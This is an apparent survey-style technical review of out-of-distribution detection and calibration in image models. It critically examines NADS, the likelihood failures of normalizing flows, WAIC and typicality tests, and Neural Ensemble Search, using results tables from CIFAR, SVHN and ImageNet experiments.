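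| ECE, frozen networks, CIFAR-100 | ViT: 28.9% | BiT: 15.3% | 13.6 points |
| Brier score, same networks | ViT: 0.402 | BiT: 0.442 | None (0.040 better) |
| Share of ImageNet answered at over 95% accuracy | EfficientNet-V2-XL: 0% | ViT-B/32-SAM: about 50% | About 50 points |

These pairs are not typical. For error ranking, the correlation of 0.03 with accuracy gives a rough idea of the typical loss. If accuracy carries no information about error ranking, choosing a network by accuracy alone should on average give an AUROC near the median of 85%, about 3.5 points below the best network's 88.5%. In this collection the loss was easy to avoid, because the network with the best error ranking was also the fourth most accurate of the 523.

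The correlations among the most accurate fifth, about 105 networks, can be used to estimate roughly how many are better at detecting unseen classes than the most accurate one. If accuracy and detection follow a joint normal distribution, 20 to 30 would be better on average. About 52 would be better than a network chosen at random from the same group.

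## NADS: searching for a distribution of architectures to detect outliers

Accuracy is little help in choosing the best outlier detector among good classifiers. Ardywibowo and colleagues proposed Neural Architecture Distribution Search (NADS) in 2020, which searches among generative models instead of classifiers. It returns a probability distribution over architectures rather than a single one. An ensemble of five networks drawn from that distribution flags an image as an outlier if the image gets a low score.

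The ensemble can't classify images. It would screen them before they reach a classifier, so its results can't show which architectures give a classifier good uncertainty estimates.

### Normalizing flows and Glow

NADS searches among normalizing flows. A flow is a network that computes an invertible function $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ until the $z$ of a training image looks like a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The probability density of any image then follows from a formula that *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) takes as its starting point:

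$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of $z$ under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for stretching by $f$. For example, if $f(x)=2x$ in one dimension, $f$ maps a small interval around $x=0$ to one twice as long, which contains twice as much probability. The density at $x=0$ is therefore 0.80 instead of the Gaussian's 0.40.

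Ordinary networks are not invertible, and the determinant is expensive for an image with thousands of pixel values. The affine coupling layer solves both problems. It splits its input into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and changes only one of them:

$$y_b=x_b,\qquad y_a=s(x_b)\odot x_a+t(x_b)$$

An inner neural network takes $x_b$ as input and outputs a scale $s$ and a shift $t$ for every value in $x_a$. The step's output still contains $x_b$, so $s$ and $t$ can be recomputed to undo the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of $s$. The inner network does not have to be invertible, so it can use any operations, even pooling.

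*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) built a flow by repeating a step that rescales each channel, mixes the channels with an invertible 1×1 convolution, and then applies a coupling layer. Every inner network had the same hand-designed structure of three convolutions, with 512 channels in each hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension, compared with 3.49 for the earlier Real NVP. Bits per dimension is the NLL in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. NADS keeps Glow's outer structure and searches for the inner networks.

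### Why outliers can get higher likelihoods

Detecting outliers by flagging the images that a generative model rates as unlikely can fail completely, because the model may assign outliers higher likelihoods than images like those it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but 2.39 on the house numbers of SVHN, which were not in its training data, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. With 3,072 values per image, the average log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits higher for SVHN. Two other families of generative models, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same fault.

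*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports an AUROC of 5.5% for a Glow on this pair of datasets, far worse than guessing, when the least likely images are flagged as outliers. Flagging the most likely images instead would give 94.5%. But for a Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, flagging the least likely images gives 99.1%, and the reversed rule would give 0.9%. Without examples of the outliers, nobody can tell which rule to use.

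Part of the explanation may be that, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost no probability. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, about $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers occupy a similar region, with high density but almost no samples. This would explain why a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

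Kirichenko and colleagues found a more mechanical cause in the coupling layers. A large scale $s$ raises the volume term, but it also pushes $y_a$ away from the centre of the Gaussian unless the shift $t$ cancels most of that effect. To choose $t$, the inner network has to predict the pixels in $x_a$ from those in $x_b$. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network learns to copy them. This works just as well on images it has never seen, and especially well on house numbers, which have large patches of a single colour. The flow therefore gives high likelihoods to smooth images regardless of their content.

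### Subtracting the disagreement

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, tried to repair the likelihood by training several models and penalising images on which they disagree. Their score is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistic from Bayesian model comparison:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance run over the models $\theta$. The hope is that the models agree on images like the training data, which constrain them all, and disagree elsewhere. Suppose five models give these log-likelihoods to a familiar image and an outlier:

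| Image | Log-likelihoods | Mean | Variance | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (familiar) | −102, −100, −101, −99, −98 | −100 | 2 | −102 |
| House number (outlier) | −80, −95, −90, −100, −85 | −90 | 50 | −140 |

The house number has a higher mean likelihood than the truck, which makes it look more normal. Subtracting the variance gives the house number a score of −140 and the truck a score of −102, so a threshold between the two would flag the house number as an outlier.

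The result depends on the units, because the variance is in squared units and the mean is not. Dividing every log-likelihood in the table by 100 gives a WAIC of −1.000 for the truck and −0.905 for the house number, so the outlier again scores higher. Log-likelihoods for real images are large numbers, which gives the variance great weight. The house numbers' lead of 3,300 bits is about 2,300 nats (natural-log units). A standard deviation of 48 nats, only about 0.02 bits per dimension, gives a variance large enough to cancel that lead. Slight differences between training runs could therefore decide whether WAIC works.

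Choi and colleagues computed WAIC from five Glows with the same architecture and different random starts. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 7.5% to 100% against SVHN, and from 75.6% to 99.7% against the celebrity portraits in CelebA. They couldn't explain the improvement. In a toy experiment with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre, just as likelihood is, so it should have missed outliers that land there.

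In their 2019 typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues report that they could not reproduce this result. With five Glow models of their own, the WAIC scores of house-number images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early, as Choi's group had done, made no difference. NADS, published a year later, still describes WAIC as robust and bases its search on it.

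### From one architecture to a distribution

The members of Choi's ensemble differ only in their random initialization. Ardywibowo and colleagues let the architecture vary as well, and chose the distribution $p(\alpha)$ over architectures that maximizes the WAIC of the training images. The mean and variance in WAIC are then computed over architectures $\alpha$ drawn from that distribution.

The overall network has four blocks of 32 Glow steps. Inside each coupling layer, the search fills every position with one of nine operations: average or max pooling, four kinds of convolution, a skip connection, the identity, or the zero operation. For each position it learns a probability $\phi_i$ for every operation. It then repeats these steps:

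1. Draw four architectures at random according to the current probabilities. They share weights, as in a supernet.
2. Compute the log-likelihoods of a batch of four training images under each architecture.
3. Estimate the WAIC from these values.
4. Adjust both the shared weights and the probabilities $\phi$ to raise it.

The obstacle is in step 4. Drawing an operation at random is a jump from one option to another, and a jump has no gradient. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces it with something smooth. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) explains the underlying trick. For each operation, draw $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$. The operation with the largest $\log\phi_i+g_i$ is then an exact random draw with probabilities $\phi$. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the noise but turns the choice of the largest value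 into a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

$$\tilde b_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\phi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\phi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The layer outputs an average of all the operations' outputs, weighted by $\tilde b_i$, much as in DARTS but with new noise at every draw. For example, if three operations have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60. An exact draw would therefore pick the second operation. At a temperature of 0.1 the weights are 0.002, 0.998 and 0.000, which is close to the exact draw. At 1.5 they are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08.

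*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes how samples approach a single option as the temperature nears 0 and an equal mix of all options as it grows. NADS sets the temperature to 1.5, so the four "architectures" in each step are blends of all the options. These blends probably disagree with one another less than the distinct networks in the final ensemble do.

The search ran for 10,000 steps and took less than a day on one consumer graphics card. At four images per step, it used 40,000 images, less than one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ardywibowo and colleagues then drew five architectures from the learned distribution, trained each from scratch for 150,000 steps, and used the ensemble's WAIC as the outlier score. They weighted each member in proportion to its architecture's probability, which counts that probability twice because more probable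 architectures were already more likely to be drawn.

### What the objective rewards

The search uses no outliers, and on training images WAIC penalises disagreement between architectures. The best possible WAIC comes from putting all the probability on the single architecture with the highest likelihood, because a distribution's mean log-likelihood can't exceed that of its best member and its variance can't be less than zero. A perfect optimiser would therefore find the same architecture as an ordinary search for likelihood, and all five members of the ensemble would share it. Ardywibowo and colleagues nevertheless say that their loss accounts for the diversity of the architectures, which should make their likelihoods differ on outliers.

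The published settings suggest that NADS stays far from this optimum. It uses the Adam optimiser, which typically moves a parameter by at most about one learning rate per step. At the learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps add up to a change of at most about 0.1. If the search stores the probabilities as logarithms, starts with them all equal and uses this learning rate for them too, an operation's probability can rise only from 1/9, or 11%, to about 13%. The five sampled architectures would then be close to random draws from the search space.

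In either case, the ensemble's diversity comes from stopping early and from the size of the search space, since the objective does nothing to maintain it.

### The architectures it preferred

Across five datasets, the most probable architectures had simple early layers, with a few convolutions or average pooling. Their deeper layers were more complicated and often had skip connections, as in a ResNet. Max pooling almost never appeared.

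A coupling layer passes $x_b$ on unchanged and stays invertible whatever its inner network does, so the flow as a whole loses no information. Ardywibowo and colleagues conclude that operations which discard information are unsuitable for detecting outliers, but this doesn't follow from how a flow works. Max pooling may just be worse at predicting pixel values.

NADS describes the preference for average pooling as surprising, but it makes sense for likelihood, because the average of the surrounding pixels is a good guess at a missing pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that guessing from neighbouring pixels is why flows assign high likelihoods to outliers. Early average pooling may therefore make the flow a better model of images in general without making it a better detector. The sampled architectures could also generate decent images without further training, which again shows that they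 model images well. Testing whether these features help detection would require putting max pooling back, or removing the skip connections, and measuring the change in AUROC.

### Detection results

NADS was compared with three methods that use classifiers to detect outliers. The baseline used the maximum softmax probability. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, the temperature-scaled score from the AutoOD comparison. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with small ImageNet pictures as outliers, ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trained the detector on an additional dataset of outliers, which also improved its detection of kinds of outliers not in that dataset.

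With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Places365, a collection of scene photographs, as the outliers, NADS had an FPR95 of 0.012%, compared with 57.77% for Outlier Exposure. Ardywibowo and colleagues describe this in their abstract as an "up to 57% improvement in accuracy", though it is a reduction in FPR95, not a gain in accuracy. It is the largest gain over Outlier Exposure in the paper, and some of the others are close to zero or negative.

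The results on CIFAR-10 are the most useful because they include an ensemble of identical Glows. All the figures are FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better:

| Outliers | Softmax, hand-designed | Softmax, DARTS | ODIN | Outlier Exposure | Identical Glows | NADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 30.5 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 8.4 | 50.1 | 17.1 |
| Texture | 39.8 | 24.3 | 76.2 | 14.9 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Places365 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 19.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
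| LSUN | 14.6 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.1 | 35.7 | 45.4 | 26.6 | 65.1 | 36.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.3 | 11.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two-valued noise | 6.9 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

NADS detects textures, scenes and noise almost perfectly but does much worse on the images most like CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier's softmax score has a slightly lower FPR95 than the NADS ensemble, although NADS has the better AUROC (91.2% against 88.7%). Outlier Exposure beats NADS by about ten points on CIFAR-100 and nine on SVHN.

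The paper tests 21 pairs of familiar and outlying data across its four training datasets. NADS has a lower FPR95 than Outlier Exposure on 17 of them, a strong record for a method that uses no outliers and no labels. FPR95 and AUROC sometimes rank the methods differently. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the outliers, Outlier Exposure has a lower FPR95 than NADS (42.9% against 45.9%) but also a lower AUROC (86.9% against 94.4%). ODIN has the lowest FPR95 of the three, at 32.8%.

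### How much the search contributed

Ardywibowo and colleagues use DARTS to argue that a search has to be designed for uncertainty. They ran a DARTS-style search for accuracy and scored the resulting classifier by its softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a lower FPR95 than the hand-designed baseline on only two of the seven sets of outliers, although they describe it as an improvement. Its FPR95 was 19.5% on SVHN, compared with 30.5% for the baseline, and 30.0% on LSUN, compared with 14.6%.

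NADS beats the DARTS classifier on most pairs, but the two differ in more than the objective. The DARTS network is a single classifier that learns from labels and detects outliers with its softmax probability, while NADS has five flows that learn without labels and detect outliers with WAIC. Any of these differences could explain the better detection.

The ensemble of identical Glows is a much fairer comparison, since it uses the same kind of model. Replacing its fixed architecture with searched ones cut the FPR95 from 50.1% to 17.1% on SVHN, from 65.1% to 36.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 34.4% to 0.4% on LSUN. These large reductions are good evidence that something about the NADS architectures helps.

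The search mattered little on Places365, where Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 19.1%, an ensemble of identical Glows had 1.0% and NADS had 0.0%. The ensemble achieved 18 of the 19 points of improvement without any search. The headline result uses the same outliers with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, but the paper doesn't report an ensemble of identical Glows for that setting. Most of the 57-point improvement there probably also comes from using flows and WAIC.

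Even the comparison with identical Glows can't show that the search found anything. Its gain combines the effects of the search, the search space and the variety of the ensemble, which three further ensembles could separate:

- Five architectures drawn at random from the same search space. If they did as well as NADS, the gain would come from the space, and the learning-rate calculation above makes this a real possibility.
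- Architectures that a search had chosen for likelihood alone, which would test whether subtracting the variance during the search is worth anything.
- One NADS architecture trained from five random starts, which would separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of a better design.

Ardywibowo and colleagues report none of them. They also don't give the spread over repeated runs, which matters because different groups have got very different results from ensembles of identical Glows. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 100%, Ardywibowo and colleagues got 93.5%, and Nalisnick's group could not separate the datasets. If the ensemble in the NADS paper had matched Choi's, the search could not have improved on it for that pair.

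### The effect of enlarging the images

NADS resizes every image to 64×64 pixels. Enlarging the 32×32 images in CIFAR and SVHN quadruples the number of pixels without adding detail. Most of the new pixels are close to an average of their neighbours, depending on the resizing method. Photographs from Places365 start out much larger, so they keep sharp detail when shrunk to 64×64.

A flow trained on enlarged images would learn that pixels are highly predictable from their neighbours, so it would give a sharp photograph a very low likelihood, whatever the photograph shows. NADS may therefore be detecting the original resolution of some outliers rather than their content. No published experiment tests this, but much of the table is consistent with it. NADS and the identical Glows do very well on textures and scenes, and do worst on SVHN and CIFAR-100, which are enlarged in the same way as the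 training images.

LSUN fits the resolution explanation less well. It also contains scene photographs, yet identical Glows had an FPR95 of 34.4% on it, and NADS had 38.9% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Shrinking all the outliers to 32×32, then enlarging all the images together, would settle whether resolution is responsible. If the FPR95 on Places365 stayed near zero, resolution would not be the explanation.

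### What likelihood can and cannot detect

In research on the problem that NADS set out to avoid, the strongest support for changing the architecture comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who altered coupling layers by hand. They put a narrow bottleneck in the inner network so that it could no longer copy pixels. A single Real NVP with this change, trained on pictures of clothing, gave handwritten digits a lower likelihood than clothing, whereas the ordinary version gave them a higher one. The change helped less when the model was trained on celebrity portraits, and house numbers still got a slightly higher likelihood than the portraits. They also changed which pixels each layer sees, with similar partial success.

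These experiments used one flow and no variance penalty, so they isolate the effect of the architecture better than NADS does. They also suggest a different search, because the bottleneck helps by making the inner network worse at a shortcut, and a search that rewards likelihood on training images may well favour networks that are good at it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that a model's likelihood on the training set doesn't determine the density it assigns to outliers. For any model with a bounded density, one can construct another that has the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at a chosen set of outliers. The construction moves probability from places with no training data into tiny regions around the outliers. The proof also covers WAIC on training images, since it depends only on the densities at those images. Two distributions over architectures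 can therefore have equal WAIC and behave quite differently on new data, so NADS's ability to detect outliers must come from the built-in tendencies of the networks.

Changing the flow's input had a larger effect than changing its layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a Real NVP on features from a pretrained classifier instead of on pixels, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6.0% to 73.3%. Training a flow to give known outliers a low likelihood also worked, but the benefit did not always extend to other kinds of outliers. A flow trained this way on house numbers still gave celebrity portraits about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure partly avoids this problem by training on a large and varied set of outliers.

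Nalisnick and colleagues kept the model and replaced the rule. Their typicality test flags a batch of $M$ images if its average NLL is too far from the average on the training data, in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon$$

Here $\hat H$ is the training average, and the threshold $\epsilon$ comes from resampled batches of validation images. The house numbers in SVHN fail the test because the model gives them too high a likelihood. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

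The need for batches is a serious limitation, because images usually arrive one at a time and from mixed sources. Ardywibowo and colleagues present their ensemble as a way around it, since it scores one image with five models instead of several images with one model. The two are only loosely equivalent, because five estimates of one image's likelihood reduce the error from the choice of model but add no information about other images from the same source. WAIC also treats only low scores as suspicious, so it accepts an outlier if all five models assign it similar, extremely high likelihoods, while the typicality test would flag it.

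Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if a flow learned the true density exactly. Density depends on how the data are represented. Converting images to another format without losing information stretches some regions of the space and compresses others, and so changes which images have the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable conversion can give every point any chosen density. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels are close to black and a few are white. The white pixels are so close together in colour space that their density equals that of the black ones, and a density test flags only a particular dark grey.

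Their objection applies to the mean term in WAIC but not to the variance term. Rewriting an image in another format adds the same amount to its log-likelihood under every model, which changes the mean but not the variance. An outlier score based on the variance alone would therefore not depend on the format, at least for models already trained. All the NADS results use the combined score, so they don't show how well the variance alone would detect outliers.

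Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density by that of a background model, because the stretching cancels in the ratio. However, choosing the background amounts to guessing what outliers look like. Ardywibowo and colleagues had objected to training on outliers for the same reason.

Flows still have this fault. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from the CIFAR-10 and SVHN example that Nalisnick's group published in 2018. Two other recent papers on continuous flows, which transform the data gradually instead of in separate layers, look for a better score instead of a better architecture. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) test whether the $z$ of an image looks like Gaussian noise. They find that outliers produce noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood doesn't capture. Their test works on single images, needs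 no outliers and, unlike likelihood, does not favour simple images.

Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same fault in speech synthesis models, where the outliers were mispronounced sounds. Scores based on a sound's path through the flow detected mispronunciations better than likelihood did.

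## Neural Ensemble Search: choosing architectures that work together

The NADS experiments did not settle whether an ensemble benefits when its members have different architectures. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) tested this with better controls, on ordinary image classifiers, in *Neural Ensemble Search for Performant and Calibrated Predictions*. Most people build an ensemble by finding the best single architecture and training several copies of it. Neural Ensemble Search (NES) instead searches for a set of architectures whose averaged predictions have a low loss.

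### A pool of networks and a greedy choice

For an ensemble of $M$ base learners, NES tries to solve

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{\theta_i,\alpha_i}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{train}(f_{\theta,\alpha_i})$$

where $f_{\theta,\alpha}$ stands for the class probabilities from a network with architecture $\alpha$ and weights $\theta$, and the loss is NLL. The problem is nested like the one in DARTS, but the outer loss applies to the average of $M$ networks while each network still trains alone. Zaidi and colleagues kept the training separate because earlier work had found that training all members through one shared loss gives worse ensembles.

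An exact solution is infeasible, so NES first trains a pool of $K$ networks and then chooses $M$ of them with a greedy procedure called ForwardSelect. Starting from an empty ensemble, ForwardSelect repeatedly adds whichever network gives the ensemble the lowest validation loss, until it has $M$ different networks. Choosing 10 networks from a pool of 400 takes only 3,955 loss calculations.

The two versions of NES differ in how they build the pool. NES-RS uses random search:

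1. Draw $K$ architectures uniformly from the search space.
2. Train each one separately.
3. Run ForwardSelect on the $K$ trained networks.

NES-RE adapts regularized evolution:

1. Draw and train 50 architectures. They are the first population and also the start of the pool.
2. Run ForwardSelect on the population to get ten networks, and pick one of the ten at random as the parent.
3. Make a small random change to the parent's architecture, train the result and add it to both the population and the pool.
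4. Remove the oldest network from the population but keep it in the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pool contains $K$ networks, then run ForwardSelect on the whole pool.

Ordinary regularized evolution takes the most accurate network in a sample as the parent. In NES-RE, a mediocre network can become a parent if it corrects the others' mistakes.

### Why weaker members can make a better ensemble

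Suppose the validation set has two images. Two identical networks give the true class a probability of 0.7 on the first image and 0.2 on the second, so each has an average NLL of 0.98, and so does their ensemble. If the networks instead specialise, one might give the true classes 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. Each then has a worse average NLL of 1.20, but averaging their predictions gives the true class 0.5 on both images, which lowers the ensemble's NLL to 0.69.

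A search that ranks networks one at a time would reject both specialists. Even ForwardSelect, which is greedy, can miss the pair. If the pool also contains one of the 0.7-and-0.2 networks, ForwardSelect picks it first because it has the lowest loss alone. Adding the best partner then gives an NLL of 0.76, so ForwardSelect never finds the pair with 0.69.

Zaidi and colleagues describe the effect of diversity with an imaginary "oracle" ensemble, which answers each image with the prediction of whichever member gives the true class the highest probability. Nobody can build one without knowing the answers, but its loss is easy to compute on labelled data, and for NLL

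$$\text{oracle loss}\;\le\;\text{ensemble loss}\;\le\;\text{average member loss}.$$

The left side holds because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. The right side follows from Jensen's inequality, because $-\log$ is convex and so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The three values are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.20 for the two specialists, and all three are 0.98 for the identical networks.

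Zaidi and colleagues therefore treat a low oracle loss as a sign of diversity, though it is a rough one. An average of $M$ probabilities is at least $1/M$ of the largest, so the ensemble loss can be up to $\ln M$ above the oracle loss, which is 2.30 for ten members. Lowering the oracle loss can also make an ensemble worse. Suppose two identical networks give the true class a probability of 0.9 on each of two images, for an ensemble loss of 0.11. If a network that gives 0.99 on one image and 0.3 on the other replaces one of them, the oracle loss falls from 0.11 to 0.06 while the ensemble loss rises to 0.28. NES avoids this problem because it minimises the ensemble loss directly and requires no definition of diversity.

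Neural Ensemble Search can only help if different architectures make different mistakes. To check, Zaidi and colleagues drew five architectures from the DARTS space, trained each from 20 random starts on CIFAR-10, and plotted how similar the 100 sets of predictions were. The predictions clustered by architecture, meaning that a new random start changed a network's predictions less than a new architecture did.

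### Against the best architecture in the space

Every architecture in the NAS-Bench-201 space has already been trained three times, which allows an unusually strong test of NES. Zaidi and colleagues could compare it with a deep ensemble of three copies of the architecture with the lowest validation loss in the entire space. No search for a single architecture in that space could find one with a lower validation loss.

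They also tested the ensembles on corrupted images, at severities from 1 to 5. For these tests ForwardSelect chose the ensemble on corrupted validation images instead of clean ones. The best architecture had no such help, so a second baseline matters more here: three copies of the best architecture that random search could find when it, too, ranked candidates on the corrupted validation images. The figures are classification errors in per cent:

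| Test images | Best architecture, three copies | Random-search architecture, three copies | NES-RS | NES-RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, severity 3 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10, severity 5 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 26.4 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, severity 3 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100, severity 5 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
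| ImageNet16-120, clean | 49.9 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 47.9 |

On clean CIFAR-100 images, NES-RS beats the best architecture by 3.1 percentage points, and neither method uses corrupted images in that comparison. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that choosing architectures together can beat choosing the best one. On clean CIFAR-10, the best architecture does better. NES-RS leads by about two points on ImageNet16-120, but that test set has only 3,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

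At severity 5, much of the apparent gain comes from using corrupted validation images. On CIFAR-100, NES-RS has an error 10.2 points lower than the best architecture, but only 4.8 points lower than the baseline that also used corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the lead shrinks from 13.8 points to 4.6. The results at severity 3 are more favourable to NES. The best architecture is the stronger baseline there, even without seeing corrupted images, and NES-RS beats it by 5.1 and 7.9 points.

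The absolute errors in this table may not be comparable with those from Dong and colleagues' searches. Those searches found single networks with about 6% error on CIFAR-10, lower than any of these ensembles, which suggests that the two groups used different data splits. Comparisons within the table should be safe.

### Corrupted validation images as a search signal

Selecting ensembles on corrupted images is sensible in its own right, and it needs no retraining because the pool stays the same and only the images used for selection change. Zaidi and colleagues used four kinds of corruption for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) and fifteen others for testing, so no ensemble was tested on a kind of corruption used to select it. But the test corruptions included three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur, which are similar to speckle noise and Gaussian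 blur.

Zaidi and colleagues also selected a separate ensemble for each severity and tested it at that same severity, which assumes that the severity is known in advance. In practice, a camera has to use one ensemble in clear weather and in fog, and nobody can tell beforehand how bad the fog will be. A fairer test would choose one ensemble on a mixture of severities and test it at all of them.

NES-RE also used corrupted images during the evolution, choosing at random between the clean and corrupted validation sets each time it selected a parent. When Zaidi and colleagues removed the corrupted images from this step, the ensembles for corrupted data got worse. They fell behind even NES-RS but still beat the deep ensembles. This version still used corrupted images for the final selection, so it doesn't show how robust an ensemble would be if the whole search used only clean images.

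### Where the calibration gain comes from

ForwardSelect minimises NLL, so any improvement in ECE is a by-product. Zaidi and colleagues report that NES reduces ECE on CIFAR-10 by up to 40%. These are the figures in the DARTS space for ensembles of ten networks, chosen from pools of 400. AmoebaNet is the design that Real and colleagues' regularized evolution found for accuracy, while the random-search architecture again had the benefit of corrupted validation images. All figures are in per cent:

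| Severity | Error, random-search architecture | Error, NES-RE | ECE, AmoebaNet | ECE, random-search architecture | ECE, NES-RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 10.8 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 28.9 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 10.5 |

The 40% reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) is relative to AmoebaNet at severity 5, where the error falls from 17.4% to 10.5%. Against the fairer baseline, the reduction at that severity is 27%. ECE does not fall on clean images, because every ensemble of this size is already well calibrated on them. The same is true of Fashion-MNIST, where all the methods have an ECE of about 0.5%.

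If both ensembles are overconfident throughout, their average confidence on corrupted images equals accuracy plus ECE. This is 73.3% for the deep ensemble and 73.1% for NES-RE at severity 5, and 80.1% and 80.4% at severity 3. NES-RE is therefore about as confident as the deep ensemble, and its ECE is lower because it classifies more of the images correctly.

A user benefits either way, and higher accuracy is the better way to close the gap. But the ensemble's confidence does not seem to have become a better guide to when it is likely to be wrong. Anyone with corrupted validation images could also use them to fit a temperature for the deep ensemble. These experiments leave out that obvious comparison, so it is unknown how much of the ECE advantage would remain.

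Zaidi and colleagues ran one small experiment on OoD inputs. They trained NES ensembles and deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, then compared the entropy of their predictions on Gaussian noise and on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The NES ensembles were more uncertain than the deep ensembles on the noise but similarly uncertain on the house numbers, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer NES for detecting unfamiliar photographs.

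### Do the members really disagree more?

Zaidi and colleagues prefer the explanation that varying the architecture makes the members more diverse, but their measurements on clean CIFAR-100 only partly support this. "Disagreement" in the table is based on how often two members predict different classes, evidently scaled by how often they are wrong, since networks this accurate could not otherwise reach 0.9. Anchored ensembles are deep ensembles in which training pulls each member towards its own random starting point.

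| Ensemble of ten | Disagreement | Average member NLL | Oracle NLL | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-search architecture | 0.831 | 1.405 | 0.635 | 33.2 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.946 | 1.552 | 0.502 | 31.6 |
| DARTS | 0.935 | 1.491 | 0.509 | 30.9 |
| Anchored, DARTS | 0.839 | 1.290 | 0.583 | 30.9 |
| NES-RS | 0.934 | 1.467 | 0.498 | 30.7 |
| NES-RE | 0.943 | 1.487 | 0.487 | 30.4 |

The NES ensemble has weaker members than an ensemble of copies of the random-search architecture, but its members disagree more and its error is lower, which fits the explanation well. But copies of AmoebaNet disagree with one another as much as the members of the NES-RE ensemble do, even though they share one architecture. NES-RE beats them because its members are better, with an average NLL of 1.49 against 1.55. So variety is not the only advantage of NES, and against some baselines it may not be an advantage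 at all. The lead over DARTS here is also small, at half a percentage point.

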